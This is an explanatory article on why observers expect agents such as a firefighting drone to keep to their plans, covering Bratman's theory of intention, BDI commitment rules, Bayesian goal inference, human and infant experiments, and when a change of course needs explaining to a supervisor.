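# Why people expect an agent to keep to its plan, and when a change of plan needs explaining

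## Plans, observers and changes of course

People who watch a robot or software agent form a view of what it is doing and assume it will continue. Plan continuity means that an agent keeps pursuing its current goal and course of action. A plan deviation is an action or change of course that departs from what the observer thought the agent's plan was. Philosophers of intention, psychologists who study how people interpret one another's actions, and engineers who build robots and planning software have all studied parts of the subject. The engineers want to build agents whose behaviour people can follow, and which explain themselves when they do something people did not expect.

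Suppose a firefighting drone is flying to a fire on a ridge, Fire A. Its supervisor, who is also watching other aircraft, sees it as a symbol moving steadily across a map. Eight minutes before it is due to arrive, the symbol turns left, away from the ridge, and nothing on the screen explains the turn. The steering may have failed, or the drone may have detected a second fire, Fire B, which is growing faster. If it has detected Fire B, the turn is correct and calling the drone back would be a mistake. The supervisor has to decide whether to intervene without knowing which explanation is right.

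The case follows the experience of researchers at SRI International, a Californian research institute. In *Explanation to Avert Surprise*, Gervasio, Myers and colleagues (2018) recall watching their own agents veer off course, suspecting a fault, and then finding a good reason for the change. The setting also has a real counterpart at NASA's Ames centre, where Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues worked on the assistant described in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting* (2024).

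The drone's turn raises three questions. Why did the supervisor expect the drone to keep going toward Fire A, when nobody had promised that it would? How can the drone's software model that expectation, so that it can predict when a turn will look wrong? And which departures from the plan need explaining, given that a supervisor would soon stop listening to a drone that announced every small correction?

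### Agents, goals and plans

In this field, an agent is a system that acts on its own in some environment. In their automated planning textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (2024), Ghallab, Nau and Traverso prefer the word "actor" and include both robots and purely software systems such as web services. The definition does not require consciousness or human-like thought.

A goal is a condition that the agent works to bring about. In the textbook's notation, the goal states of a goal *g* are all the states of the world in which *g* holds. The goal "Fire A is out" holds whether the drone arrived from the north or the south, and whether it needed one load of water or three.

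A plan is an organised set of actions that the agent predicts will lead to its goal, *g*. In the simplest case it is a sequence of actions, and a function γ(*s*, *a*) gives the state that results from action *a* in state *s*. To check a plan, the planner starts from the current state, applies γ to each action in turn, and sees whether *g* holds in the final state. This check uses the agent's model of the world, so a plan can pass it and still fail when the agent carries it out.

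A policy assigns an action to each situation the agent might meet. The drone's plan might be to fly to the ridge, drop the water and return to base. A policy would also cover what to do if the battery runs low halfway or a gust pushes the aircraft off course. An observer sees only the agent's behaviour, which *Explicability?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018), a survey of work on interpretable agents, describes as one particular instance of a plan or policy. The observer does not see what the agent would have done in other situations.

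During execution, the agent carries out its plan, reading its sensors and adjusting as it goes. In their textbook, Ghallab and colleagues give three reasons why execution may not go as predicted: trouble with the agent's hardware or control software, wrong information in its model, and outside events. Sometimes the agent can cope by repeating or skipping steps of its plan. Otherwise it must replan, which means making a new plan during execution because the situation, the information or the priorities have changed. They treat replanning as a normal part of acting and expect plans to fail in open, changing environments.

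How often an agent replans is a design choice that the supervisor will notice. The textbook sets out two procedures. One calls the planner again before every action, so the agent can use an unexpected opportunity such as a faster route. The other keeps the current plan until it runs out or a simulation predicts that the rest of it will not work. This saves planning effort if the simulation takes little computation, but the agent can miss a better plan when one appears. If two drones flew the same mission, the one that replanned at every step would probably change course more often, and some of its turns would save only a few seconds.

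Replanning and plan deviation can each occur without the other. Suppose the drone has followed one policy since take-off: go to Fire A, unless a faster-growing fire appears, in which case go there. When Fire B appears and the drone turns, it has not replanned, because the turn was part of its policy from the start. It has deviated only from what the supervisor took the plan to be. The drone may also discard its whole plan and make another whose first ten minutes look exactly the same, so the supervisor sees no change during that time. A middle case arises when the plan leaves details open. Nau (2025), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, a set of lecture slides for the textbook, points out that an agent cannot plan everything in advance, so its plans stay abstract and partial until it needs the detail. If the drone's plan was only to go to Fire A and the supervisor pictured a straight line,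 a curved approach departs from the supervisor's picture but not from the plan.

### What the supervisor believes about the drone

An observer is a person who sees some of the agent's behaviour and forms beliefs about it. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, distinguish people who debug a system, people who watch it, and people who share a task with it. Someone debugging will accept a technical explanation that would be useless to a busy teammate. The drone's supervisor mostly watches but can also step in. Most research has assumed a passive observer, who only watches, as did every study that Chakraborti and colleagues surveyed.

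Three easily confused descriptions of the drone are involved during the flight. The first is the drone's actual model, which contains its real goals, abilities and current information. The second is the supervisor's model of the drone, and the third is the drone's estimate of the supervisor's model. Either of these last two may be wrong. The drone's estimate is its observer model, meaning the agent's representation of what a person believes about its goals, abilities, situation and likely next actions. The agent has to estimate these beliefs because it has no direct access to them. Persiani and Hellström (2026), in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, write the structure of an observer model as "R thinks that [O thinks that R's goal is G]", where R is a robot, O is an observer and G is a goal. Psychologists call reasoning about beliefs about beliefs a second-order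 theory of mind.

Each layer can go wrong on its own. For example, the drone may be heading for Fire B while the supervisor believes it is heading for Fire A. If the observer model records this belief correctly, the software can predict that the supervisor will be surprised and send a message. If the model wrongly records that the supervisor has already seen Fire B, the software sends nothing. If it wrongly records that the supervisor has not seen Fire B, the software sends a message about something the supervisor already knows.

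An observer model has to cover more than the agent's goals. Chakraborti and colleagues also include the beliefs, capabilities and reward function (the score that the agent tries to maximise) that the observer ascribes to the agent, as well as what the observer can see and how much reasoning the observer can do. A supervisor who knows about both fires but cannot compare flight times mentally may still find the better order puzzling. The supervisor's model may also contain plans that the drone could not carry out, such as flying straight through air too turbulent for it. Sreedharan and colleagues make the general point that a person's model of an agent describes what the person expects, which the agent may be unable to do.

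Behaviour can therefore be surprising without being wrong. Sreedharan and colleagues note that a toddler who makes the best possible chess move will astonish adults, because the move does not fit what they believe about toddlers. The drone's turn may likewise be the best available action and still surprise observers, because it does not fit what they believe about the drone.

Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) found some evidence that an observer model helps. In *What Do You Think I Think?*, people taught a virtual agent a rule for sorting cards into two bins. One version of the agent kept a running estimate of what the teacher believed it had learned, allowing for two common biases in the teacher's reasoning. When this estimate differed from what the agent actually knew, the agent told the teacher, for example, that they seemed to want it to know the rule concerned shape, but that the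 rule could still concern fill. Two comparison versions lacked the estimate but could also make two statements at a time, so that the amount of feedback would not explain any difference. In data from 30 participants, teachers chose more informative cards after feedback from the version with the observer model. They also rated that feedback more useful, averaging 3.62 against 3.14 for each of the others. However, their confidence in the agent did not rise, teaching sessions took about as long, and many participants could not tell the versions apart. The task was simple and involved no change of plan, so the result supports the general idea more than its use in firefighting.

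### Four changes that can look the same

The left turn on the supervisor's map could come from any of four changes, which differ in what has altered inside the drone.

| Kind of change | What has altered | Example | If the supervisor keeps watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New goal | The set of goals | The drone detects a stranded group and goes to rescue it | It heads for a place that was not on its list |
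| New route to the same goal | The path only | The drone flies around dangerous winds | It bends back toward Fire A |
| Reordering of existing goals | The order of the goals | Both fires were on the list; B is growing faster, so B now comes first | It goes to Fire B, then to Fire A |
| Noise or error in execution | Neither goals nor plan; the movement fails to follow them | A gust, a drifting position sensor, a failing rudder | It corrects itself, or wanders |

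When the drone turns, the behaviour in the last column has not happened yet. Even that later behaviour may not show whether the drone has gained a new goal or reordered its old ones. In either case it can fly the same path to Fire B, and a supervisor who does not know the drone's list of goals cannot tell from that path alone which change occurred. Methods for explaining agents often cannot distinguish the two either. Montese observes in *Explaining Agent Intentions* that many of them assume an agent has a single goal or several unrelated goals. Under a single-goal assumption, a reordering can only appear as a new goal.

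The boundaries also depend on how broadly one describes the goal. If the drone's goal is "put out Fire A, then Fire B", flying to B first is a reordering. If the goal is "put out every fire in the valley", the same flight is a new route to an unchanged goal. Neither description is wrong, but the supervisor's own description is the useful one for predicting surprise, because the supervisor's expectations are based on it. For example, a supervisor who has told a crew on the ridge that water is eight minutes away is thinking about Fire A.

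An engine fire is harder to classify. The fire itself belongs with the errors in execution, but a drone that responds by abandoning its mission and looking for somewhere to land has adopted a new goal for a very good reason. When a supervisor wonders whether the drone changed course because of a fault or for a good reason, the answer can be both.

### Inferring a goal from a turn

To estimate how the supervisor will interpret the turn, the drone's software needs a way to infer probable goals from observed actions. Most of this inference relies on two tools. Measures of legibility (how quickly and surely an observer can infer the goal from the behaviour seen so far) and predictability (how well behaviour matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect) also use them.

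Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence. For a goal and an observed action it reads:

P(goal | action) = P(action | goal) × P(goal) / P(action)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer assigned to the goal before seeing the action. P(action | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that an agent with that goal would take that action. Dividing by P(action) makes the probabilities of all candidate goals add up to one.

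The likelihood comes from a model of noisy-rational choice, in which the agent is more likely to take an action the better it serves the goal, but may still take a poor one. Persiani and Hellström score an action by a ratio *R*, the cost of the best plan for the goal divided by the cost of the best plan that includes the action. An action that adds no cost scores 1, and a wasteful one scores less. The action's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power *R*/τ, where τ, the temperature, sets the amount of noise. The term "temperature" comes from physics, where the same formula is called the Boltzmann distribution. The formula describes how likely the observer finds each action, and does not imply that the drone picks its headings at random.

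Suppose the drone reaches Fire A in eight minutes by flying straight on, and in ten by the best route that starts with the left turn. For a drone bound for Fire A, straight on then scores 1 and the turn scores 8/10, or 0.8. Let Fire B be the mirror image, with 1 for the turn and 0.8 for straight on, and set τ at 0.1. A drone bound for Fire A then turns left with probability 0.12, and a drone bound for Fire B with probability 0.88. The supervisor knows about both fires and starts out 90 per cent sure of Fire A. After the turn, Fire A gets 0.90 × 0.12, about 0.107, and Fire B gets 0.10 × 0.88, about 0.088. Dividing by the total gives Fire B a probability of 45 per cent, so the supervisor's strong prior still keeps Fire A slightly ahead. If the drone makes a second choice of the same kind in the same direction, the probability of Fire B rises to 86 per cent.

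The calculation assumes that the drone is heading for the same fire from start to finish. To allow for a switch during the flight, the observer's model also needs a goal-switching probability, which is the chance that the agent changes its goal between one action and the next.

How much a turn changes the supervisor's belief depends on the temperature, τ. With τ at 0.5, the supervisor expects a much sloppier drone, and the same turn raises the probability of Fire B only from 10 to 14 per cent. As τ approaches zero, the supervisor expects perfection, and a single turn makes Fire B practically certain. If the supervisor gives such a turn exactly zero likelihood under Fire A, one caused by a gust rules out Fire A for good, even if the drone then flies straight to it. Yet almost all the studies that Chakraborti and colleagues covered in 2018 assumed perfect rationality, and they name only one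 that used the noisy version for its model of the human.

The result changes again for a supervisor who has never heard of Fire B. This supervisor considers only two possibilities, a working drone on its way to Fire A (95 per cent) and a drone with broken steering (5 per cent), which is as likely to turn as not. With τ back at 0.1, the first turn raises the probability of a fault to 18 per cent, the second to 48 and a third to 80. The same moves that would have persuaded the better-informed supervisor that the drone was going to Fire B persuade this one that it is broken. A real supervisor might think of another fire unprompted, but Bayes' rule only divides probability among the possibilities already being considered, so Fire B gets none until a person or the drone reports it.

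## Why an agent holds to a plan

People tend to finish what they have decided to do, and a supervisor who expects the drone to keep flying to Fire A is probably relying on long experience with people. The philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential account of why people hold to their plans and why doing so is usually reasonable. Engineers have since based the design of software agents on it.

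### Bratman's argument

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman asks why people form intentions about the future when they could decide what to do as each moment arrives. He starts from the fact that people have limited time and attention for deliberation, and the moment when they must act is often a bad time to deliberate. Deciding in advance lets their earlier thinking govern what they do later.

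People also need to coordinate with their later selves and with others. Bratman's example is his intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday. It helps him arrange the rest of his weekend, and it lets his wife plan to meet him. His plan is still partial because he has not yet worked out how to get to the airport. Intending to fly means he must decide that, and his other intentions limit his options. He cannot take the afternoon limousine, because he has arranged to see an old friend then.

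Forming an intention early is useful only if the agent mostly keeps to it. If Bratman reconsidered Sunday's flight every time he learned something new, deciding early would save him no thought, and his wife could not rely on the decision. He concludes that a reasonable agent leaves its intentions alone by default and needs a reason to reconsider them. Commitment, in this sense, is an agent's disposition to keep an intention unless certain conditions for dropping it are met.

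Reconsidering a plan is worthwhile only when the gain from switching outweighs the effort of thinking again and reworking any other plans that depend on it. Suppose someone has decided to go to the theatre and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected. Thinking again might confirm the decision, and the effort would be wasted. It might instead change the decision, but for a gain too small to justify the effort. Unfortunately, a person usually cannot tell whether reconsidering is worthwhile without doing it.

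Bratman argues that people rely on habits that lead them to reconsider their plans in some situations and not in others, and that a habit is reasonable if it serves the person well enough in the long run. Part of the benefit is social. People will go out of their way to make lunch appointments with a friend who is known for keeping them. So a person can be reasonable in carrying out an intention even when deliberating again would have led to a different choice. Most of the objections concern this last step.

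### Does stability protect bad choices?

Bratman counts only the future drawbacks of changing a plan, which are the effort of thinking again and the arrangements that the change would upset. His argument therefore differs from what psychologists call the sunk cost fallacy, which is sticking with a losing course because of what one has already put into it. If the drone is halfway to Fire A, the fuel it has burned is no reason to continue, but a ground crew that has positioned itself to meet the drone may be one. An onlooker could easily mistake one motive for the other, since the drone flies on in both cases.

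Bratman considers a related worry, which the philosopher J. J. C. Smart first raised against rule-based versions of utilitarianism. If a person adopts a habit only because it has good results, it seems superstitious to follow it when the results will plainly be bad. Smart called this "rule-worship". Bratman replies that such habits govern only unclear cases. When it is obvious to someone that reconsidering would be worth the trouble, and they have no special reason to distrust their own judgement, they must reconsider. In unclear cases, a good habit will still sometimes preserve a bad choice, which Bratman accepts because nobody can tune such habits perfectly.

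A puzzle by Gregory Kavka shows where the limit matters. A billionaire will pay a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, really intends to drink a mildly sickening toxin the following afternoon. He pays in the morning, before the drink. Edward McClennen argues that a reasonable person would adopt a policy of sticking to such intentions, win the money and then drink. Bratman disagrees, because by the afternoon drinking would obviously achieve nothing.

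But he suggests that the answer may differ for machines. A designer who chooses how readily an agent reconsiders its plans cares about how well the agent does over its whole working life, and need not make an exception for obvious cases if the agent would do better without one. On this view, a well-designed drone might keep to a plan that a reasonable pilot would reconsider.

### Does intending something add a reason to do it?

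Another objection is that intending to do something can't by itself make it a better option. Suppose that going to Fire B is worth 10 and going to Fire A is worth 9, but the drone's software picks Fire A by mistake. If the intention added 2 to the value of Fire A, Fire A would now be worth 11, and the mistaken choice would become the correct one. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Bratman raised the problem in his 1987 book, *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, and agrees that intentions don't add value to an option. He says they supply "framework reasons", which settle which questions the agent has to answer and which options it considers.

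According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), this reply leads to a dilemma. If the benefits of a good habit count in favour of each action it produces, intentions provide extra reasons after all, and bootstrapping returns. If they do not count, a person may have good reason to maintain a habit of reasoning badly. Bratman has since argued that consistent plans are valuable in themselves, as part of governing one's own life. He also accepts that rationality forbids only certain combinations of attitudes. For example, it is irrational to intend to put out Fire A, believe that this requires refilling the tank, and not intend to refill it. A person can resolve this by deciding to refill the tank or by giving up on the fire, so rationality does not require keeping the original intention. Philosophers still dispute whether such requirements of rationality exist. Critics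 such as Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny think they are a myth, and that only the ordinary reasons for each action count.

Engineers can build agents without settling this question. In *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, Cariani makes the same point about a related dispute, over whether intentions are anything more than combinations of beliefs and desires. A designer can represent intentions separately in the software because they have a different function there from beliefs and desires, whatever they turn out to be in people.

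### Rules for dropping a goal

To build commitment into an agent, a designer has to state exactly when the agent may give a goal up. In 1990 Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, did so in formal logic, using what they called a persistent goal. An agent has *p* as a persistent goal when three things hold:

- it believes that *p* is false now;
- it has chosen to aim for a future in which *p* is true;
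- it will not drop that aim before it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true.

An intention to act is then a persistent goal of having knowingly done the action. The conditions depend on what the agent believes, so a drone with a faulty heat sensor may conclude that Fire A is out and leave while the fire is still burning.

Under this definition, the discovery of Fire B is no reason to abandon Fire A. Fire A is still burning and the drone can still reach it, so a drone with this persistent goal would fly on, however fast Fire B was growing. Cohen and Levesque therefore also define a version that is relative to a further condition, *q*, and let the agent drop the goal once it believes that *q* is false. If *q* is "Fire A is the most urgent fire in the valley", the turn toward Fire B breaks no commitment. A supervisor who knows the goal but not the condition will still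 be surprised. (In later work on teams, the two added a duty to tell one's partners before dropping a shared goal.)

In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991), Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff distinguished three strengths of commitment. "BDI" stands for belief, desire and intention, which a BDI agent stores separately.

| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | The drone's pump jams | Headquarters gives Fire A to another crew |
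|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | Flies on | Flies on |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or no longer believes success is possible | Gives up | Flies on |
| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or success is no longer among its goals | Gives up | Gives up |

An open-minded drone also gives up when the pump jams, because Rao and Georgeff do not allow an agent to keep a goal it thinks is impossible. Single-minded commitment is slightly weaker than Cohen and Levesque's basic version, because a single-minded agent can give up once it no longer believes success is possible, whereas Cohen and Levesque's agent cannot give up until it believes success is impossible. If smoke hides the ridge and the drone cannot tell whether any approach remains open, the two rules can give different results.

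### How often to think again

These rules cover when an agent may drop a goal, but not how often it should check. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) had proposed an architecture in which a filter discards any option that conflicts with the agent's current plans, so that the agent spends no time on it. A second mechanism, the filter override, lets some conflicting options through for consideration. The agent may still reject them, as when the drone weighs up Fire B but decides on Fire A.

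Cariani explains that the override has to take less effort than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything all the time. Because it takes less effort, it will sometimes be wrong. He proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option looks valuable enough on some single measure that takes almost no effort to check. For example, the drone might already receive each fire's rate of growth from its sensors, and could reopen its decision whenever a new fire's rate passed a set level. It would compare flight times, wind and water only after that.

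In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested how often an agent should reconsider its plan. They used a version of Tileworld, a simulated grid on which an agent scores points by reaching holes that appear and disappear, and measured effectiveness as the agent's score divided by the highest score available. A bold agent carried out its whole plan before reconsidering, and a cautious one reconsidered after every step. When the world changed slowly, bold agents did better because cautious ones spent time confirming plans that were still good. When it changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better because they noticed when a hole had gone or a better one had appeared.

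A small calculation shows why the result reverses. Suppose the drone's flight to Fire A has ten legs of one minute each. After each leg except the last, a cautious drone hovers for 12 seconds to reconsider, while a bold one flies straight through. If the fire has a 1 per cent chance of going out during each leg, the bold drone wastes an average of 0.4 minutes flying to a fire that has gone out, and the cautious drone loses an average of 1.7 minutes to hovering. If the chance is 10 per cent per leg, the bold drone wastes 3.5 minutes and the cautious one loses 1.2. If reconsidering took no time, the cautious drone would never do worse than the bold one, which agrees with Bratman's premise that commitment is useful because deliberation uses resources.

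### People in a grid game

Bratman's argument is about what is reasonable. In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested what people actually do. They asked 50 students to steer a figure across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two restaurants, both equally far from the start, in as few steps as possible. The instructions warned that each step had a 10 per cent chance of drifting off course, but did not mention intentions or commitment.

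For nine rounds the drift was random. In the tenth, the program waited until the player first moved toward one restaurant and away from the other, then pushed the figure one cell the opposite way. This left the restaurant the player had been heading for two steps farther away than the other. Still, 35 of the 50 players (70 per cent) went back to it. An agent that simply maximised its expected reward never went back in 50 simulated runs.

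The players also limited their own options. In another experiment, they came to a crossroads where one path led to a single restaurant and an equally short one kept both restaurants within reach. People who had taken four steps before the crossroads chose the single-restaurant path 86 per cent of the time. An online group that started at the crossroads chose it only 34 per cent of the time, so people who had not yet settled on a destination preferred to keep both available.

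These commitments were fairly weak. Persisting after the drift added two steps in a game with a small bonus. In a further experiment, players collected dots one after another, with a leftover dot and a new one always on the screen. When the leftover dot was five steps farther than the new one, they went for it in only 17 per cent of rounds, though that was still more than the 4 per cent for a new dot that was five steps farther than the leftover one.

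The same game offers a rough test of Bratman's two reasons for holding to a plan. If people persist because thinking takes time and effort, extra time should make them more willing to change plans. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues, in *Intentional Commitment as Goal Perseverance in Human Planning*, added a pause of two or five seconds after each drift, and persistence fell from 70 to 30 per cent with either pause. Each pause group had only 20 people, and data collection was unfinished. A pause also breaks the rhythm of pressing keys, so some of the original persistence may have come from that rhythm. Still, persistence was 30 per cent even when people had plenty of time to count the squares.

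If people also keep to a plan so that others can predict what they will do, they should be more committed when other people are present. In *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues ran the drift game in four settings with 50 people in each.

| Setting | Kept their first destination after the drift |
|---|---|
| Alone in a private room | 56% |
| Beside an AI player on the same grid | 88% |
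| Beside a human player on the same grid | 92% |
| Alone on the grid, with another person in the room | 86% |
| Ideal optimiser, for comparison | 0% |

In the last human setting, the extra person sat behind the player, reading a book and not watching. The AI player's partners believed it was a human in another room, so the 88 per cent figure does not show how people behave when they know they are playing beside a machine. Players in both shared games were told that the other player's choices did not affect them.

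The measured effect of company depends partly on the comparison group. The 86 per cent who persisted in company is clearly higher than the 56 per cent who persisted alone in this study. When Cheng and colleagues compared it with the 70 per cent in the earlier study, the rise was only borderline significant (p = 0.054), while the rise to 88 per cent beside the AI player was statistically significant. Company probably strengthens commitment, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

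### Acting for an imagined observer

In *Intentional commitment through an internalized theory of mind*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2022) suggest that people playing alone make themselves predictable because they act partly for an imagined observer, having learned in company to keep track of how their actions look. Their model of this idea works in stages.

The simulated agent begins without a commitment and plans its steps using the average of the two destinations' rewards. After each step, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the imagined observer would assign to each destination, based on the path so far. When the two probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the agent commits to one destination, drawn at random in proportion to those probabilities, and stops counting the reward for the other.

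From then on, the agent also receives a bonus for moves that make its choice plain. If *s* is its present position and *s′* the next one, the bonus is

P(*s′* | *s*, chosen goal) / [P(*s′* | *s*, goal A) + P(*s′* | *s*, goal B)]

Suppose the agent has chosen goal A and reaches a crossroads where one path leads only to A and the other leads to both A and B. An agent heading for A would take either path with probability 0.5, while one heading for B would always take the shared path. The path that leads only to A earns a bonus of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0), or 1, and the shared path earns 0.5 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.33. The agent adds this bonus, multiplied by a weight α, to the reward for reaching its goal, so it prefers the path that reveals its goal.

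With a threshold of 0.08 and α at 5.5, the model closely matched people's choices at the crossroads (a correlation of 0.98). Cheng and colleagues had adjusted both numbers to fit the results of just five conditions, so the close match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems. A better test applied the same settings to a drift that left the agent equally far from both destinations. The simulated agent returned to its first destination 90 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for people and 55 per cent for a reward maximiser.

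They then showed recorded paths to 60 new participants, who guessed the destination partway through. At the eighth step, the participants' average confidence in the true destination was 0.73 for paths that people had made, 0.75 for the model's and 0.66 for the reward maximiser's. Committed movement therefore made the destination easier to guess, although the people who moved this way had no audience. They may have imagined one, but someone who only wanted to avoid the temptation to switch would choose the same paths, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. The model also has no term for thinking time, so it cannot explain why a short pause reduced persistence so much.

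### An agent with no commitment

The reward maximiser in these experiments chose each step by comparing the expected rewards from its current position, and kept no record of where it had been heading. Most of the time, this made little noticeable difference. In the nine rounds of random drift in 2023, it ended at the destination it had first moved toward 92 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for people. It usually kept to its first destination because each step toward a destination made that one easier to reach than the other. When a push made the other destination closer, most people went back toward their original destination, but the maximiser never did.

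Cheng and colleagues warn psychologists about this gap, because they often use reward maximisers as models of human planning. It also matters to anyone who expects a machine to behave like a person. Suppose a gust leaves the drone nine minutes from Fire A and eight and a half from Fire B, and the fires are equally urgent. A human pilot who had set out for Fire A would quite likely carry on. A drone that minimised flight time would turn towards Fire B, and might turn back after the next gust.

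People readily see a commitment where there is none. In 71 per cent of the rounds in which the AI player moved toward a destination first in the shared game, its human partner went to the other destination, as though the first had been claimed. But the AI player had broken the tie between destinations at random and did not take its partner into account. The human players thought they were playing with a person, so the effect might be weaker if they knew they were playing with a machine.

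A designer can give a maximiser something like commitment by adding a penalty for each change of destination. If the penalty is equivalent to one minute, the drone ignores the half-minute saving and flies on to Fire A, but still turns for a saving of two minutes. This is a numerical version of Bratman's test of whether the benefit of switching outweighs its disadvantages. To apply the penalty, the software has to store the drone's current destination as well as its position. The maximiser in the grid game never stored its destination.

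## Why observers expect a goal to persist

Someone watching the reward maximiser in the grid game would probably see it as heading for one of the restaurants, although it stores no destination. Psychologists have found that people interpret movement this way from infancy, and have built mathematical models of how adults infer a goal and how long they expect it to last.

### What infants expect

Infants cannot report their expectations, so researchers measure how long infants look at an event. An infant who sees the same event repeatedly looks at it less and less, which psychologists call habituation. If the researcher then changes the event and the infant looks longer, the infant has noticed the change and probably found it unexpected.

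In 1995, Gergely and colleagues showed 12-month-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a barrier to reach a larger circle. They then took the barrier away. Infants looked longer when the small circle jumped as before than when it went straight across, even though the jump was familiar and the straight path was new. A comparison group, who had seen the circle jump with no barrier in its way, showed no such difference. Infants who had seen the barrier seem to have understood the jump as a way to reach the larger circle. They expected the small circle to keep that goal and take the shortest route available.

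Amanda Woodward's 1998 experiment, described in *Infants' Understanding of Object-Directed Action* (Robson and Kuhlmeier, 2016), separated the goal from the movement in another way. Infants of six and nine months watched a hand reach for one of two toys until they lost interest, and Woodward then swapped the toys' positions. The infants looked longer when the hand reached to the old place for the other toy than when it reached to the new place for the original toy. Other researchers have since extended the procedure to scenes in which a whole agent approaches an object, as Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) note. Those scenes resemble a drone crossing a map more closely than a reaching hand does.

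### Goals or habits?

The infants may have only learned to associate the hand with the toy, or expected repeated events to continue. Gergely's result suggests that infants weren't attributing a habit of movement, because they would then have expected another jump. Woodward's result is harder to interpret, since reaching for the same toy could also be a habit.

Buresh and Woodward (2007), in *Infants track action goals within and across agents*, found that infants of 9 and 13 months tied a reaching goal to the person they had watched and did not carry it over to someone else. (The older infants did carry over a word that a person had used for an object, which makes sense because speakers share words.) A simple link between hands and toys would not depend on whose hand it was. According to *Twelve-Month-Olds' Understanding of Intention Transfer through Communication*, the effect also depends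 on whether the action looks intentional or accidental. However, habits also belong to particular people, so neither finding settles whether infants attribute goals or habits.

The most direct test of repetition comes from Hernik and Southgate's *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* (2012). They showed 32 nine-month-olds a red block that repeatedly approached a single target by a curved path. For half the infants, a wall blocked the straight path, so the block had to go around it. The other half saw the same curved path with no wall. The target then moved to the other side of the screen, and a new object appeared in its old place.

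Infants who had seen the wall looked for an average of 10.8 seconds when the block went to the new object and 7.4 seconds when it went to the old target. Infants who had not seen the wall averaged 5.1 and 6.0 seconds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups had seen the block reach the target equally often, so repetition alone did not create the expectation. The infants also needed to see that the path made sense as a way to reach the target.

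Some researchers had argued that infants could not predict what an agent would do when a new object appeared, because they did not know which object the agent would prefer. The infants in Hernik and Southgate's study had no information about the block's preferences but still expected it to go to the old target. The study was small, with 16 infants in each group, and looking times cannot show exactly what the infants attributed to the block. An infant who attributed nothing like a goal to the block, but expected it to take efficient routes to a familiar object, would behave the same way.

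Researchers also disagree about how much experience of acting infants need before they expect another person's goal to persist. Liu and Almeida (2022), in *Knowing before doing*, describe two sets of results from infants too young to reach and grasp. In some studies, infants who had practised picking up toys with Velcro mittens came to expect a person to keep reaching for the same object. In others, infants expected this under some conditions without any practice. Butterfill (2021), in *Goals and Targets*, treats this as a puzzle, since infants' own abilities seem to limit some of their goal tracking but not all of it.

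### Planning in reverse

Researchers often model how adults infer goals by starting with a planner, which works out suitable actions for a given goal. An observer has to reason in the other direction, from the actions to a goal that would explain them. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum call this inverse planning (*Action understanding as inverse planning*, 2009).

Their method first calculates the best way to reach each possible goal from every position, which gives the cost of each available move. A noisy-rational formula and Bayes' rule then give the probability of each goal, as in the calculation for the drone's turn. A parameter β controls the noise in the opposite direction to the temperature τ, so a higher β means a more consistent agent.

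Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman walking down a street who stops, turns and runs the other way. An observer could explain this in several ways, depending on what they assume about goals.

| Model | What the observer assumes | Why the woman turned |
|---|---|---|
| M1 | She has one fixed goal | She is taking an erratic route to it |
| M2 | She has one goal at a time, which may change after any action | She changed her mind |
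| M3 | She has a final goal and may have a subgoal on the way | She finished an errand and is going on |
| H | Her goal is probably whatever she last moved toward | She is going where she is now heading |

H is a rule of thumb that uses only an agent's latest movement. Baker and colleagues included it to test whether people use the agent's whole path or only its current direction.

### A belief that allows for a change of goal

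M2 adds a goal-switching probability, *s*, to the calculation. To see how *s* affects the observer's belief, suppose there are two targets, A and B. The agent steps toward its current goal with probability 0.8 and toward the other with probability 0.2. Let *b* be the observer's current belief that the goal is A.

Before the next step, the observer has to allow for a switch. The agent will be pursuing A if it was pursuing A and did not switch, or if it was pursuing B and did. The probability of A is therefore

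*p* = *b*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *b*)*s*

The observer then sees the step and applies Bayes' rule to *p*. After a step toward A, the new belief is

*b′* = 0.8*p* / [0.8*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*)]

After a step toward B, 0.2 and 0.8 switch places. If *s* is zero, *p* equals *b*, and the formula becomes the ordinary calculation for a fixed goal.

Suppose the observer starts out thinking that targets A and B are equally likely to be the agent's goal, and the agent takes three steps toward A followed by two toward B. The table shows how strongly the observer believes the goal is A after each step.

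| Goal-switching probability | Step 1, to A | Step 2, to A | Step 3, to A | Step 4, to B | Step 5, to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.985 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

With *s* at 0.1, the belief in A after the third step is 0.953. Allowing for a switch lowers it to 0.953 × 0.9 + 0.047 × 0.1, or 0.862. The step toward B then gives A a weight of 0.862 × 0.2 = 0.172 and B a weight of 0.138 × 0.8 = 0.110, so the belief in A falls to 0.61. The same calculation for the fifth step gives 0.26.

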